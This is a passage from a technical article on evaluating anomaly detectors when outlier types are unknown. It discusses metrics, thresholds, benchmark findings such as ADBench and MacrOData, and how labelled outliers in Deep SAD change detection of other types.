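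*Exploring the Impact of Outlier Variability on Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Ok, Klüttermann and Müller, 2024) tested the effect of base rates more widely. It ran four common detectors on 37 of the ADBench datasets, with two kinds of test set. The first held all of a dataset's outliers and an equal number of normal inputs, so the base rate was always 50%. The second was a random 30% of the data, so the base rate varied from dataset to dataset.

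With the base rate fixed, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC had a rank correlation of 97%, and their values differed by less than 0.01 on average. PR-AUC and F1 also agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 depending on the threshold. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC agreed considerably less when the base rate varied, so much of their apparent disagreement comes from differences in the base rate.

Ok and colleagues conclude that the choice between ROC-AUC and PR-AUC matters little when the base rate is stable. That may be too strong, because they computed the correlation across datasets of very different difficulty, and any two reasonable measures will give higher scores on easy datasets than on hard ones. Two good detectors on the same dataset have much closer scores, and the measures could still rank them differently. Also, PR-AUC at a base rate of 50% is a poor guide to precision in a factory where one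 nut in a thousand is bent. The experiment still supports giving known and unknown types equal base rates before comparing PR-AUC or F1.

### Choosing a model on the wrong outlier class

People use F1, PR-AUC and ROC-AUC to choose detectors as well as to describe them. They usually choose using whatever outliers they have, and Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl measured what happens when later outliers belong to a different class.

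One study took datasets with several classes and treated the largest class as normal. It trained four kinds of detector on that class alone, with various settings, and tested each version on every other class separately. It then picked the version that did best on one outlier class and checked how much worse it was on the remaining classes than the best available version.

On average, the detector chosen by ROC-AUC lost 0.8% of the achievable ROC-AUC on the other classes, but 4.8% of the achievable recall at a false positive rate of 5%. Choosing by recall at that rate instead reduced the recall loss to 3.7%.

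The average conceals some very bad cases. In one, the data were recordings of fetal heart rate, and the researchers compared two settings of an OC-SVM, a wide kernel and a narrow one. (The kernel width controls how loosely the boundary fits the training data.)

| Setting | ROC-AUC on class 5 | ROC-AUC on class 8 | Share of input space accepted as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide kernel | 0.87 | 0.02 | about 90% |
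| Narrow kernel | 0.74 | 0.99 | about 9% |

Someone who tested only on class 5 would choose the wide kernel. On class 8, that detector has an ROC-AUC of 0.02, far worse than chance. It rates nearly every outlier as more normal than nearly every normal input. The detector was trained on the same normal data in both cases, so the user could not have foreseen this failure from its training.

The last column shows the alternative that Škvára and colleagues propose, which needs no outliers. They fix the false positive rate, here at 5%, and measure the volume of the region that the detector accepts as normal. If two detectors both accept 95% of normal inputs, the one with the smaller region leaves less space where an unforeseen outlier could be accepted. To estimate the volume, they draw random points from a box around the data and count how many the detector accepts. The narrow kernel does much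 better by this criterion, and choosing it would have avoided the very poor result on class 8 but given somewhat worse performance on class 5.

In practice, the method works only with few variables. When the researchers compressed each dataset to two dimensions, choosing by volume reduced recall on other classes by 4.0%, slightly less than the 5.3% reduction from choosing by ROC-AUC. On the full datasets, the reductions were 11.6% for volume and 4.8% for ROC-AUC. The number of random points needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so 100,000 points are plenty for two dimensions but far too few for fifty. The criterion also treats every part of the box as equally likely to contain outliers, even though outliers can closely resemble normal items, as a bent nut does.

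Detectors can rank very differently when their settings are chosen without labelled outliers. In *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020) chose settings once with labelled outliers in the validation data and once with normal data only. On photographs in which the outliers were different objects, a method based on generative adversarial networks ranked first with labelled outliers and last without them, while OC-SVM and a nearest-neighbour detector went from very poor results to being among the best. The validation outliers came from the same classes as the test outliers, so the ranking with labelled outliers reflects performance on known types, even though none of the detectors had trained on an outlier.

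Two other proposals also avoid using real outliers. *Feasibility of Universal Anomaly Detection without Knowing the Abnormality in Medical Images* (2023) compares ways of choosing the training epoch from normal images alone. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) creates artificial outliers from a small set of normal images and picks the detector that finds them best. Its choice of detector therefore depends on the artificial outliers instead of the known type.

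### Thresholds set with and without outlier labels

F1 and recall need a threshold, and the way an evaluator sets it can leak information about the unknown types. Of the common ways to set it with labels, the most generous is to try every threshold on the test set and report the highest F1. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) uses this "Best-F1" procedure, describes it as standard for time series, and argues that it compares the quality of the scores without the effect of a poorly chosen threshold. That is reasonable for comparing scores, but, as with an epoch chosen on the test set, no user could obtain the resulting F1, because the choice depends on the test labels.

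Flagging as many inputs as the known number of outliers needs less information. On a set of credit card payments where 0.17% are fraudulent, *VAE-Inf* (2026) flags the 0.17% with the highest scores. This rule causes a problem in a held-out-type test if the evaluator tests known and unknown types separately. With 80 known and 20 unknown outliers, the evaluator flags the top 80 inputs in one test and the top 20 in the other. The two F1 values then come from different thresholds, and the stricter one applies to the unknown type.

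A third way to set the threshold is to maximise F1 on separate validation data that contain labelled outliers. *TRACE* (2026), an intrusion detection system, trains only on harmless activity but uses malicious examples to set its threshold this way. Any attack type among those examples is therefore a known type, although a reader who sees "only on benign" could easily assume otherwise.

If the validation outliers include only known types, the procedure is fair but can still harm detection of unknown types. Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, those of known outliers one centred on 5, and those of unknown outliers one centred on 2.5, all with a standard deviation of 1. With 9,900 normal inputs and 80 known outliers, F1 is highest at a threshold of about 3.45, where the detector catches 94% of known outliers and 17% of unknown ones. A threshold of about 2.33,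 which gives a false positive rate of 1%, would catch over 99% of known outliers and 57% of unknown ones. Maximising F1 pushes the threshold up into the gap between normal inputs and known outliers, where the unknown outliers lie in this example, because doing so removes false alarms while missing few known outliers.

Hand-written rules can overfit to a comparable degree when they are tuned on known types. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), rules tuned using 16 attack types had a recall of 0.85 on those types and 0.22 on types written later.

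Without outlier labels, the threshold usually comes from the scores of normal validation data. It can be a percentile of these scores, their maximum, or their mean plus some number of standard deviations. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025) lists this last rule alongside choosing the threshold that maximises F1. The percentile is the easiest to interpret, because setting the threshold at the 99th percentile targets a false positive rate of 1% whatever the distribution of the scores.

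The performance lost by setting a threshold without labels varies. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reports that thresholds at the 95th and 99th percentiles of normal scores gave similar results to thresholds informed by labels, and that the ranking of models was consistent. *DQS* (2025) used the highest score in the validation data as the threshold, and its F1 was always below that of the best possible threshold. F1 also fell as the validation data grew, because the data contained some unlabelled outliers and a larger sample was more likely to include one with an extreme score. A percentile is less sensitive to a few such outliers than a maximum.

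A threshold based on normal data is reliable only to the extent that later normal inputs resemble those data. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, set thresholds at the 99th percentile of harmless network traffic used for validation. When the test traffic came from the same period, the measured false positive rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the intended 1%. When the test traffic came from a later period, the rate was 1.4% to 1.6%.

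### What to report

The most useful figure is recall for each outlier type, measured at a single threshold set on normal validation data to give a stated false positive rate. Zaro reports that, at a fixed 1% false positive rate, four detectors caught 99.9% to 100% of attacks from families they had trained on but, on average, only 22.8% to 76.2% of those from a withheld family. The evaluator should also report the false positive rate on the test set, since it may have drifted from the stated rate. Comparing detectors trained with and without labelled outliers in the same way reveals what *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) calls relative scoring bias.

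Recall should be measured at a false positive rate that users would accept. Specialists told Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl that antivirus software can tolerate at most about one false alarm per 10,000 files, and recall at a 1% false positive rate is a poor guide to recall at that level. Measuring recall at such a low rate takes a lot of normal data, because even 9,900 normal inputs would produce only about one false alarm.

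When people can review only a fixed number of cases, that number can be used instead of the false positive rate. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* shows why types still have to be separated. On a company ledger of about 280,000 entries with five types of injected outlier, three detectors each had about 98 outliers among their top 100 entries. For each detector, at least 95.8 of these were of one type, entries to an account that nobody had used before. The study's alternative measure divides the 100 places equally among the types, gives any places that a small type can't fill to the other types, and doesn't count outliers beyond a type's share. By this measure, a nearest-neighbour detector did better than those three, although it found only about a third as many outliers. On three of the four company ledgers, the best detector by this measure was not the one that found the most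 outliers.

Recall on the worst type belongs beside the average, because a user who doesn't know which type will come next can't count on getting an average one. It needs some care, though, because the lowest of several noisy figures tends to be too low. If a detector really catches 80% of each of ten types and the test has 20 examples of each, the worst type will show a recall of about 66% on average. The number of examples per type should therefore appear next to each figure. With 2 out of 20 caught, as in the example above, a 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 1% to 32%. (The worst type in a test is also only the worst of the few that somebody collected.)

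If a paper reports F1 or PR-AUC by type, the types should have equal base rates. The evaluator can draw the same number of outliers from each type and repeat the draw several times, or keep all the data and calculate precision from recall and the false positive rate, using the same base rate ρ for every type. The second method also lets readers substitute the base rate they expect in their own work.

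ROC-AUC doesn't need this correction, but it is unreliable when there are few outliers. Hermary and colleagues scored inputs at random 100 times at each base rate and found that, with very few outliers, a lucky run had a ROC-AUC of about 0.75 instead of 0.5. A test with a single outlier would be expected to give this result, because its ROC-AUC under random scoring is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The number of outliers matters more than their share. With 20 outliers and 9,900 normal inputs, ROC-AUC under random scoring has a standard deviation of about 0.065, so a value of 0.60 on an unknown type is weak evidence that the detector can find that type at all.

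Finally, results should show the variation between splits as well as between repeated runs. Running the same split with five random seeds measures how much the outcome depends on chance in training and sampling, but not how much it depends on which types were held out. The effect of the held-out types can be far larger, as KDAD's results on the metal nuts showed. A narrow error bar from seeds alone can make an average look precise even when it is almost no guide to performance on the next type. The result for each held-out type should therefore be reported separately, with its spread over seeds.

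## Why detectors trained only on normal data still miss some types

A detector trained only on normal data has seen no outlier types, but it still finds some types better than others. Normal data alone don't determine how abnormal a new input is, so each detector relies on a built-in rule that makes some types easier to detect.

### Three rules for what counts as abnormal

The nearest-neighbour detector (kNN) scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest training example. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, so the same gap raises the score more where the data are dense. An isolation forest builds many trees. For each tree, it picks a random variable and a random value between the smallest and largest present, splits the data there, and repeats until each training example is alone. Inputs that take few splits to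 separate, on average across the trees, get high scores.

Suppose the nut factory makes small and large nuts and records the width and weight of good ones on a common scale. The measurements of 121 small nuts form a grid from 9.5 to 10.5 in both width and weight, with gaps of 0.1. The large nuts vary more, and 121 of them form a grid from 25 to 35, with gaps of 1. Another small nut is a little light but still good, and lies 0.3 from its nearest neighbour.

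We use k = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The kNN score is then the distance to the nearest good nut, and LOF is roughly that distance divided by the distance from that good nut to its own nearest neighbour. Among good nuts, the highest distance is 1 (the large nuts) and the highest ratio is 3 (the light small nut). Suppose the factory uses these two values as thresholds, and three faulty nuts arrive.

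| Faulty nut (width, weight) | Distance | Ratio | Good nut that takes the same path in an isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, too heavy (10, 11) | 0.5, missed | 5, flagged | (10, 10.5), in nearly every tree |
| Large, too heavy (30, 37.5) | 2.5, flagged | 2.5, missed | (30, 35), in every tree |
| As wide as a large nut, as light as a small one (30, 10) | 15, flagged | 15, flagged | (30, 25) or (10.5, 10), depending on the tree |

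The first nut is a local outlier. kNN misses it because the large nuts lie further apart than the small ones, which raises the threshold for all nuts. LOF accounts for this difference in spacing but misses the second nut, because a harmless deviation among the tightly packed small nuts has raised LOF's threshold.

The isolation forest can hardly flag any of the three nuts without also flagging good ones. Its cuts all lie within the range of the training data, so no cut can separate a nut that weighs 35 from one of the same width that weighs 37.5, or even 1,000. The third nut is a dependency outlier. A cut by width groups it with the large nuts, and a cut by weight groups it with the small ones. Either way, it then follows the same path through the tree as a good nut at the edge of that group.

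These weaknesses change if outliers get into the training data. A nut of weight 1,000 would stretch the range so far that about 97% of random cuts by weight would isolate it immediately, which helps the isolation forest detect it. But kNN and LOF do worse when outliers cluster, because once a cluster has more than k members, each outlier's k nearest neighbours can all be other outliers. Han and colleagues measured a related effect by copying the outliers in their datasets up to six times. At six copies, the ROC-AUC of detectors that don't use labels dropped by a median of 16%.

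None of the three rules can detect an outlier where normal data are dense. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) tested detectors on such outliers in two-dimensional data, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 5%. Standard detectors caught at most 6% of them, about as many as random flagging would. The paper's own detector caught about 20% by looking for places where a new batch of data is denser than a reference batch. This only works with many inputs at once.

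### What ADBench found

Of the 30 detectors in ADBench, 14 use no labels. Han and colleagues ranked these 14 by ROC-AUC on each of 57 datasets and found that none was statistically better than the rest. Some may still be moderately better than others, since a test that compares so many detectors on 57 datasets can miss differences of that size.

The differences were much clearer when the researchers injected a single type of outlier into each dataset. Of the 14 detectors, kNN was statistically the best on global outliers and LOF on local ones. kNN came first on dependency outliers, followed by LOF, and OC-SVM did best on clustered outliers. For every type except clustered outliers, the best of these detectors also beat most detectors trained on labelled outliers. *LLM as an Algorithmist* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with isolation forest and OC-SVM weak on local and dependency outliers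 and LOF weak on clustered ones.

### What later benchmarks found

The finding that no detector was statistically best is from 2022, and larger comparisons have since found significant differences. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2024) compared 33 detectors on 52 datasets. The extended isolation forest, which can split the data on a combination of variables instead of one at a time, had the highest average ROC-AUC and was significantly better than 14 others.

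They then grouped the datasets by which detectors did well on them. About a third suited LOF and similar detectors, and they called this group "local". Most of the rest formed a "global" group. LOF ranked 26th of 33 by average ROC-AUC over all the datasets but 8th on the local ones. This comparison is partly circular because LOF's own results helped define the local group. But the grouping has some independent support, because two versions of a handwriting dataset, one built to contain local outliers and the other global ones, fell into the expected groups.

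kNN was best on the local datasets and the extended isolation forest was best on the global ones, whereas in ADBench LOF was best on local outliers and kNN on global ones. Han and colleagues used "local" to describe how they generated their outliers, while Bouman and colleagues inferred it from their results, so advice such as "use LOF for local outliers" depends on which definition is meant.

*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) trained 14 detectors on normal data only and tested them on 2,446 datasets. By PR-AUC, OutFormer, a neural network pretrained on artificial datasets, was significantly better than every other detector. But its average rank was 4.84 out of 14, so other detectors did better on many datasets.

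The ordinary isolation forest came 12th of 14, although it had been third of 33 in the comparison by Bouman and colleagues. The datasets differ, but how the detectors were trained may also have contributed to the drop. Bouman and colleagues fitted each detector to all the data, including the outliers, whereas training only on normal data keeps every cut inside the normal range, as in the example of the nuts.

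Even the best detectors in MacrOData performed very differently depending on the type of outlier. OutFormer had an average rank of 1.34 on artificial outliers made by inflating the spread of normal data, but 6.76 on outliers made by breaking or reversing causal links between variables. TabPFN-OD, which predicts each variable from the others and scores the error, showed the reverse pattern, with average ranks of 8.40 and 3.10. OutFormer may have done well on the first type because its pretraining had already covered similar outliers. The model it builds on, FoMo-0D, learned from artificial outliers made in much the same way.

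More recently, *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested detectors on features that pretrained networks had extracted from images and text. Local outliers were much harder for all the methods to detect than global or dependency outliers. In this test, the local outliers were items from another class that could be mistaken for members of the normal class.

### A crude rule that scores well

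*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) showed that a simple detector can get a good average on ADBench. The detector, Quantiles, checks each variable separately to see whether its value is below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile of the normal training data. The outlier score is the share of variables with values outside this range.

Quantiles and four established detectors, including OC-SVM and two based on neural networks, were ranked by ROC-AUC on each ADBench dataset. Quantiles had the second-best average rank, behind DTE, a detector based on diffusion models. The differences between Quantiles and each of the other four were not statistically significant.

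Yet Quantiles fails on a simple case, a point in the middle of a ring of normal data. Suppose the normal points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. The 5% and 95% quantiles of each coordinate are then about −0.99 and 0.99. About 20% of the normal points fall outside these limits in one coordinate and score 0.5. The centre of the circle scores 0, the lowest possible score. Any threshold that flags it also flags every normal point, and the ROC-AUC for outliers at the centre is 0.40, worse than chance. kNN would find such a point easily, because it lies a distance of 1 from the nearest normal data.

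Quantiles can do well on ADBench only if most of the outliers there have extreme values in some variables. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from three other detectors that do well on ADBench: kNN, DTE and FoMo-0D. They showed that one version of DTE ranks inputs exactly as the average squared distance to the nearest neighbours would. FoMo-0D was trained on outliers resembling random noise. They inferred that ADBench contains mostly global outliers of this kind. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't come from inspecting the outliers, but the Quantiles result is consistent with their inference.

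A detector's average over datasets therefore depends partly on how well its rule suits the outliers that are common in the collection. In Bouman and colleagues' results, the extended isolation forest had an average ROC-AUC of 0.849 on the global datasets and 0.646 on the local ones. kNN had roughly 0.75 on the global datasets (estimated from its overall average) and 0.737 on the local ones. The extended isolation forest had the higher overall average because there were about twice as many global datasets as local ones. If more than about half the datasets had been local, kNN would have had the higher average.

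Röchner and colleagues propose comparing detectors within "scenarios", groups of applications that share features such as the type of outlier and the kind of data. This would help someone who knows which outliers to expect, but it would be less useful for unknown types, because the user can't say which scenario the next outlier will belong to.

### Several types competing for one list

*Machine learning for journal entry testing* tested which of five types of outlier an auditor would see. The researchers put all five types into each of four real company ledgers by altering 1.5% of the entries, then fitted nine detectors to the altered ledgers without labels. Each entry has an account and a contra account, which is the account on its other side.

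| Type | How the researchers made it | Which detectors put it in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme amount | Set the amount to twice the ledger's 99.9th percentile | kNN found all on the smallest ledger and about half on the next |
| Extreme payment period | Did the same to the payment period | As above |
| Unseen account | Replaced the account with one that occurs nowhere else | Principal component analysis (PCA) and two autoencoders found all on the three smaller ledgers |
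| Unseen contra account | Did the same to the contra account | None found more than 15% on any ledger |
| Unusual pair | Combined two accounts that both occur, but never together | kNN found the most on the two smallest ledgers |

kNN finds extreme values because they lie far from other entries. PCA and the autoencoders score an entry by how poorly they can reconstruct it from patterns in the ledger, and an account that nobody else uses fits no pattern.

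When an auditor can review only a fixed number of entries, one type of outlier can crowd out another. On the largest ledger, PCA and the two autoencoders filled almost the whole top 100 with unseen accounts. Even if these detectors scored extreme amounts above nearly all the normal entries, the auditor would not have seen those amounts. Recall at a fixed false positive rate would not reveal this problem, because it compares each type only with the normal entries.

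Several detectors found every unseen account on three ledgers, but none found many unseen contra accounts, even though both are the same kind of outlier in different fields. The difference comes from how the researchers turned the fields into numbers. Every account got its own column, so an unseen account produced a column that only one entry used. There were too many contra accounts for this (over 12,000 in the largest ledger), so only the twenty most common got columns, and the only other information the detectors received about a contra account was its frequency. An unseen contra account therefore differs little from a legitimate one that the company used once. Which outliers a detector misses thus depends on how the data is represented as well as on the scoring rule.

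The study also used a public artificial ledger of 102,429 entries with eight types of outlier. kNN found the most outliers in its top 1,000 entries, but its first "cross-linked clearing", a payment matched to an unrelated transaction, came at rank 4,641. Two simple detectors that check one field at a time found far fewer outliers overall, but they found at least one of every type by ranks 1,103 and 1,386. However, at least 96 of the top 100 entries on each of their lists were legitimate and involved rarely used accounts, such as rent and wages.

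No detector that worked without labels found more than 5% of the cross-linked clearings in its 1,000 top-ranked entries. Each of these clearings looks ordinary by itself, and the error shows only when it is compared with the transaction it refers to, which the detectors did not have. When the researchers scored entries by how much they differed from that transaction, all 20 cross-linked clearings ranked in the top 1,000. But they designed this check after learning which type the detectors had missed.

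## How labelled outliers change detection of other types

If a detector trained only on normal data misses a type of outlier, adding labelled examples of that type to the training data usually improves detection of it. The effect on other types is harder to predict, because recall can rise sharply on some and collapse on others. Comparing two detectors that differ mainly in whether they use labelled outliers shows how this happens.

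### A pull toward the centre and a push away from it

Deep SVDD is a normal-only detector from *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018). It trains a neural network φ that turns each input into a point, and it pulls the points for normal data toward a fixed centre c. Its loss, the quantity that training minimises, is

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights

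where the sum runs over the n training inputs. The outlier score of a new input x is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖². To bring normal points close together, the network has to pick up what normal inputs have in common, so an input without those features should land further out.

The distances would also be zero if the network sent every input to c, which would make the scores useless. To prevent this, the designers fix c before training at the average output of the initial network and leave out the constant terms that would let the network ignore its input.

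Deep SAD, from *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019), adds a push. With n unlabelled inputs and m labelled outliers, its loss is

(1/(n+m)) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (η/(n+m)) Σ 1/‖φ(x̃ⱼ) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights

The first sum runs over the unlabelled inputs, which Deep SAD treats as normal. The second runs over the labelled outliers and shrinks as they move away from the centre. η sets how strongly training pushes them away, and the designers found η = 1 worked well. With no labelled outliers, the loss is the same as for Deep SVDD. The designers also tried subtracting the labelled outliers' squared distances from the centre, but that loss has no lower limit and training diverged.

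Deep SAD is still in use. For example, *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026) builds on it to find electric arcs between a train's current collector and the overhead line.

"Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection", which introduced Deep SAD, argues that an ordinary classifier learns to recognise only outliers like those it trained on, because it assumes that members of a class resemble one another. Deep SAD doesn't assume this about outliers. It trains a network to place normal data near a central point and labelled outliers far from it, in any direction. But the loss doesn't keep other outliers far away, so the network can move them closer to the centre while it moves the labelled ones away.

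Suppose the nut factory measures how many standard deviations each nut's width and weight are from those of the average good nut, and that the two vary independently along bell curves. A very simple network scores a nut as a² × width² + b² × weight². After normal-only training, a and b happen to be equal. The factory then labels some nuts that are exactly 2 standard deviations too heavy but have ordinary widths.

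Raising b moves these heavy nuts away from the centre. Raising a mostly moves good nuts away, which increases the loss. So the loss is lowest when a = 0, which makes the detector ignore width. At a false positive rate of 5%, recall on the heavy nuts rises from about 16% to 100%. But recall on nuts that are 4 standard deviations too wide falls from 100% to 5%, so the detector flags them no more often than good nuts. A real network has many more features and would rarely drop one so completely, but the same trade-off applies.

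The strength of the push depends on how far from the centre the labelled outliers start. At distance d, the slope of 1/d² is 2/d³ in size, which is 16 at a distance of 0.5 but only 0.016 at a distance of 5. Labelled outliers can therefore change the network a lot if it places them near the centre, like normal data, but hardly at all if it already places them far out.

### Measuring the change

Ye, Chen and Zheng studied this effect in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*. They define the relative scoring bias of two detectors as the difference in their recall when both have the same false positive rate. For a first detector with score s and a second with score s′, it is

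ξ = recall of s′ − recall of s = Fₐ(F₀⁻¹(q)) − F′ₐ(F′₀⁻¹(q))

Here 1 − q is the chosen false positive rate. F₀(t) and Fₐ(t) are the shares of normal inputs and of outliers that the first detector scores at t or below, and F′₀ and F′ₐ are the same shares for the second. With q = 0.95, F₀⁻¹(q) is the threshold that 5% of normal inputs exceed, and Fₐ at that threshold is the share of outliers the first detector misses. The formula subtracts the second detector's share of missed outliers from the first's.

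A positive ξ means the second detector is better, despite the word "bias". In the nut example, where the first detector is trained only on normal nuts and the second also uses labels, ξ is about +0.84 for the heavy nuts and −0.95 for the wide ones.

Estimating ξ requires normal inputs to set the two thresholds and outliers to measure recall. Ye and colleagues prove that, if the score distributions are reasonably smooth, the estimate's error will probably stay below ε when the sample size n grows in proportion to 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of outliers in the sample. The ε² comes from sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

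The α² has a less obvious source. The proof uses an earlier bound for mixed data in which nobody has labelled the outliers. If F(t) is the share of the whole mixture that scores t or below, then F = (1 − α)F₀ + αFₐ, and the outliers' distribution has to come from subtraction:

Fₐ = (F − (1 − α)F₀) / α

Any error in F or F₀ gets divided by α. Offsetting this requires reducing the errors to α times their size, which takes 1/α² times as many examples.

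When the outliers have labels, as in a held-out-type test, the evaluator can count the misses directly. A sample of n inputs contains αn outliers, so for this step n only needs to grow as 1/(αε²). With ε = 0.05 and 1% outliers, that is 40,000 inputs instead of 4 million, before multiplying by constants. The paper's simulation suggests the bound is pessimistic. With 10,000 normal validation inputs, raising the share of outliers from 1% to 20% only halved the spread of the estimates.

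### What happened to each type

Ye and colleagues compared two detectors trained only on normal data with four that also trained on labelled outliers. Deep SVDD was the baseline for Deep SAD and a related detector, the hypersphere classifier (HSC). An autoencoder, which scores inputs by reconstruction error, was the baseline for two versions that use labels. In each experiment, one class was normal, and the four detectors that use labels also trained on one class of outlier. The researchers set all thresholds for a false positive rate of 5% and measured recall on each outlier class separately.

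One of the three datasets contains measurements of mobile-phone spectrum, with four kinds of attack as outliers. All the detectors trained on 20,000 normal measurements, and those that used labels also trained on 2,000 examples of one attack.

| Attack in the test | Recall of Deep SVDD | Deep SAD trained on narrowband 10 ms | Deep SAD trained on unblocked wideband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, 10 ms | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
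| Narrowband, 5 ms | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Wideband, blocked | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Wideband, unblocked | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Deep SVDD missed nearly all attacks of the two narrowband types, which look much like normal use. Training Deep SAD on one of these types enabled it to detect both, but it then missed at least half of the wideband attacks, nearly all of which Deep SVDD had caught. Training Deep SAD on a wideband attack did not worsen detection but improved it little, because Deep SAD still missed the narrowband attacks.

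An operator who took the natural step of labelling the attacks that got through would thus have lost much of the protection against attacks that the old detector caught. Mean recall over the three attacks that Deep SAD had not trained on in the narrowband run fell only from 0.67 to 0.60, so an operator who checked only the average would have seen little sign of this loss.

The same contrast appeared in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Tops were the normal class, with 6,000 training images, and the detectors that used labels usually had 600 images of one outlier class. Shirts look much more like tops than sneakers do.

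| Class in the test | Recall of Deep SVDD | Deep SAD trained on shirts | Deep SAD trained on sneakers | Deep SAD trained on half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Pullover | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Coat | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Dress | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Bag | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Trouser | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Boot | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
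| Sandal | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Sneaker | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training Deep SAD with shirts as labelled outliers improved its detection of pullovers and coats, but recall on boots fell from 0.92 to 0.29. Training it with sneakers improved detection of sandals and bags and barely changed detection of the remaining classes. Ye and colleagues conclude that labelled outliers close to normal data change the scores a lot and unevenly, while distant ones do little damage. This fits Deep SAD's loss, which pushes labelled outliers away from the centre most strongly when they start near it.

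The conclusion has exceptions, though. HSC trained on sneakers caught 11% of trousers, compared with 32% for Deep SVDD, although HSC's results varied widely between runs. Results on the third dataset, satellite images of soil, were also less clear. When Deep SAD trained on a soil close to the normal one, recall fell on cotton crops (from 0.96 to 0.80) and on soil with stubble (from 0.40 to 0.19), but rose on red soil (from 0.67 to 0.92). Recall did not fall on this dataset for the two autoencoders that use labels, but it had little room to fall, since the plain autoencoder caught at most 1% of three of the five outlier classes.

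The evidence about similarity is also limited. For each dataset, the researchers tried only two outlier classes as the single training class, one near the normal data and one far from it. Three near cases and three far ones can't establish how close to the normal data a labelled outlier has to be before it harms detection of other types. Training on each class in turn would have provided much more evidence.

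### When the detector learns only the known difference

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, explain why a plain classifier trained on normal data and known outliers can miss other types of outlier. The classifier learns the ratio of the two densities, h₁(x)/h₋(x), and treats an input as normal when the ratio is high. Suppose the known outliers are patients with high blood pressure. Very low blood pressure is rare among healthy patients but rarer still among those with high blood pressure, so the ratio is high and the classifier treats very low blood pressure as normal.

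In a made-up example, a typical blood pressure reading has a density of 0.03 among healthy patients and 0.001 among the known outliers, a ratio of 30. A dangerously low reading has densities of 0.001 and 0.000001, a ratio of 1,000. The classifier would therefore rate the patient with low blood pressure as more normal than a typical healthy patient. A detector that used only h₁ would give the low reading the higher outlier score.

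Lau and colleagues also ran the recent test closest to that of Ye and colleagues. They trained detectors on normal traffic and one of the four kinds of attack in NSL-KDD, a collection of network traffic. They name remote access as the known attack when describing the set-up, but treat privilege escalation as known in their results. The table gives PR-AUC, and the score expected by chance differs from row to row.

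| Attack | Chance | Plain classifier | Deep SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation (known) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.058 |
| Denial of service | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.899 |
| Probe | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.871 |
| Remote access | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.391 |

The classifier detected the known attack better than Deep SAD did, but it ranked denial-of-service attacks and probes worse than chance. Deep SAD detected both well.

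This looks more favourable to Deep SAD than the results of Ye and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Lau and colleagues did not include Deep SVDD, so we can't tell from their figures whether the labels raised or lowered detection of the unseen attacks. Deep SAD's poor result on the known attack suggests that it learned little from the labels. If so, it would have behaved much like a detector trained only on normal data. Lau and colleagues used random pseudo-outliers to improve the classifier, which raised its PR-AUC on denial of service to 0.793.

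*Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler demonstration using Colored-MNIST, which shows each handwritten digit in seven colours. Red digits and the digit one in any colour were normal, and everything else was an outlier. A classifier trained on normal images and only the blue outliers had a ROC-AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.98 for one trained with coloured pictures of letters as pseudo-outliers.

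To see what each classifier had learned, the researchers trained a second network to alter outliers until the classifier scored them as normal. For the classifier trained on letters, the altered images were red digits or ones, as they should be. For the classifier trained on blue outliers, altering a blue zero produced a roughly normal image, but altering a cyan five or a yellow eight did not. The researchers infer that this classifier had mostly learned to treat blue as abnormal.

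The ROC-AUC of 0.75 probably overstates how well the classifier detects unseen colours, because the test outliers include blue ones. If the six outlier colours are equally common and the classifier ranks blue outliers perfectly, its ROC-AUC on the five unseen colours is (0.75 − 1/6) / (5/6) = 0.70. The classifier that scored 0.98 was trained on letters in every colour, so the drop to 0.75 reflects a narrower set of training outliers. It does not show that the blue labels made detection worse than no labels would have. Deep SVDD, which was trained without labelled outliers, averaged 0.77 over seven versions of the Colored-MNIST task.

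### Whether more types help

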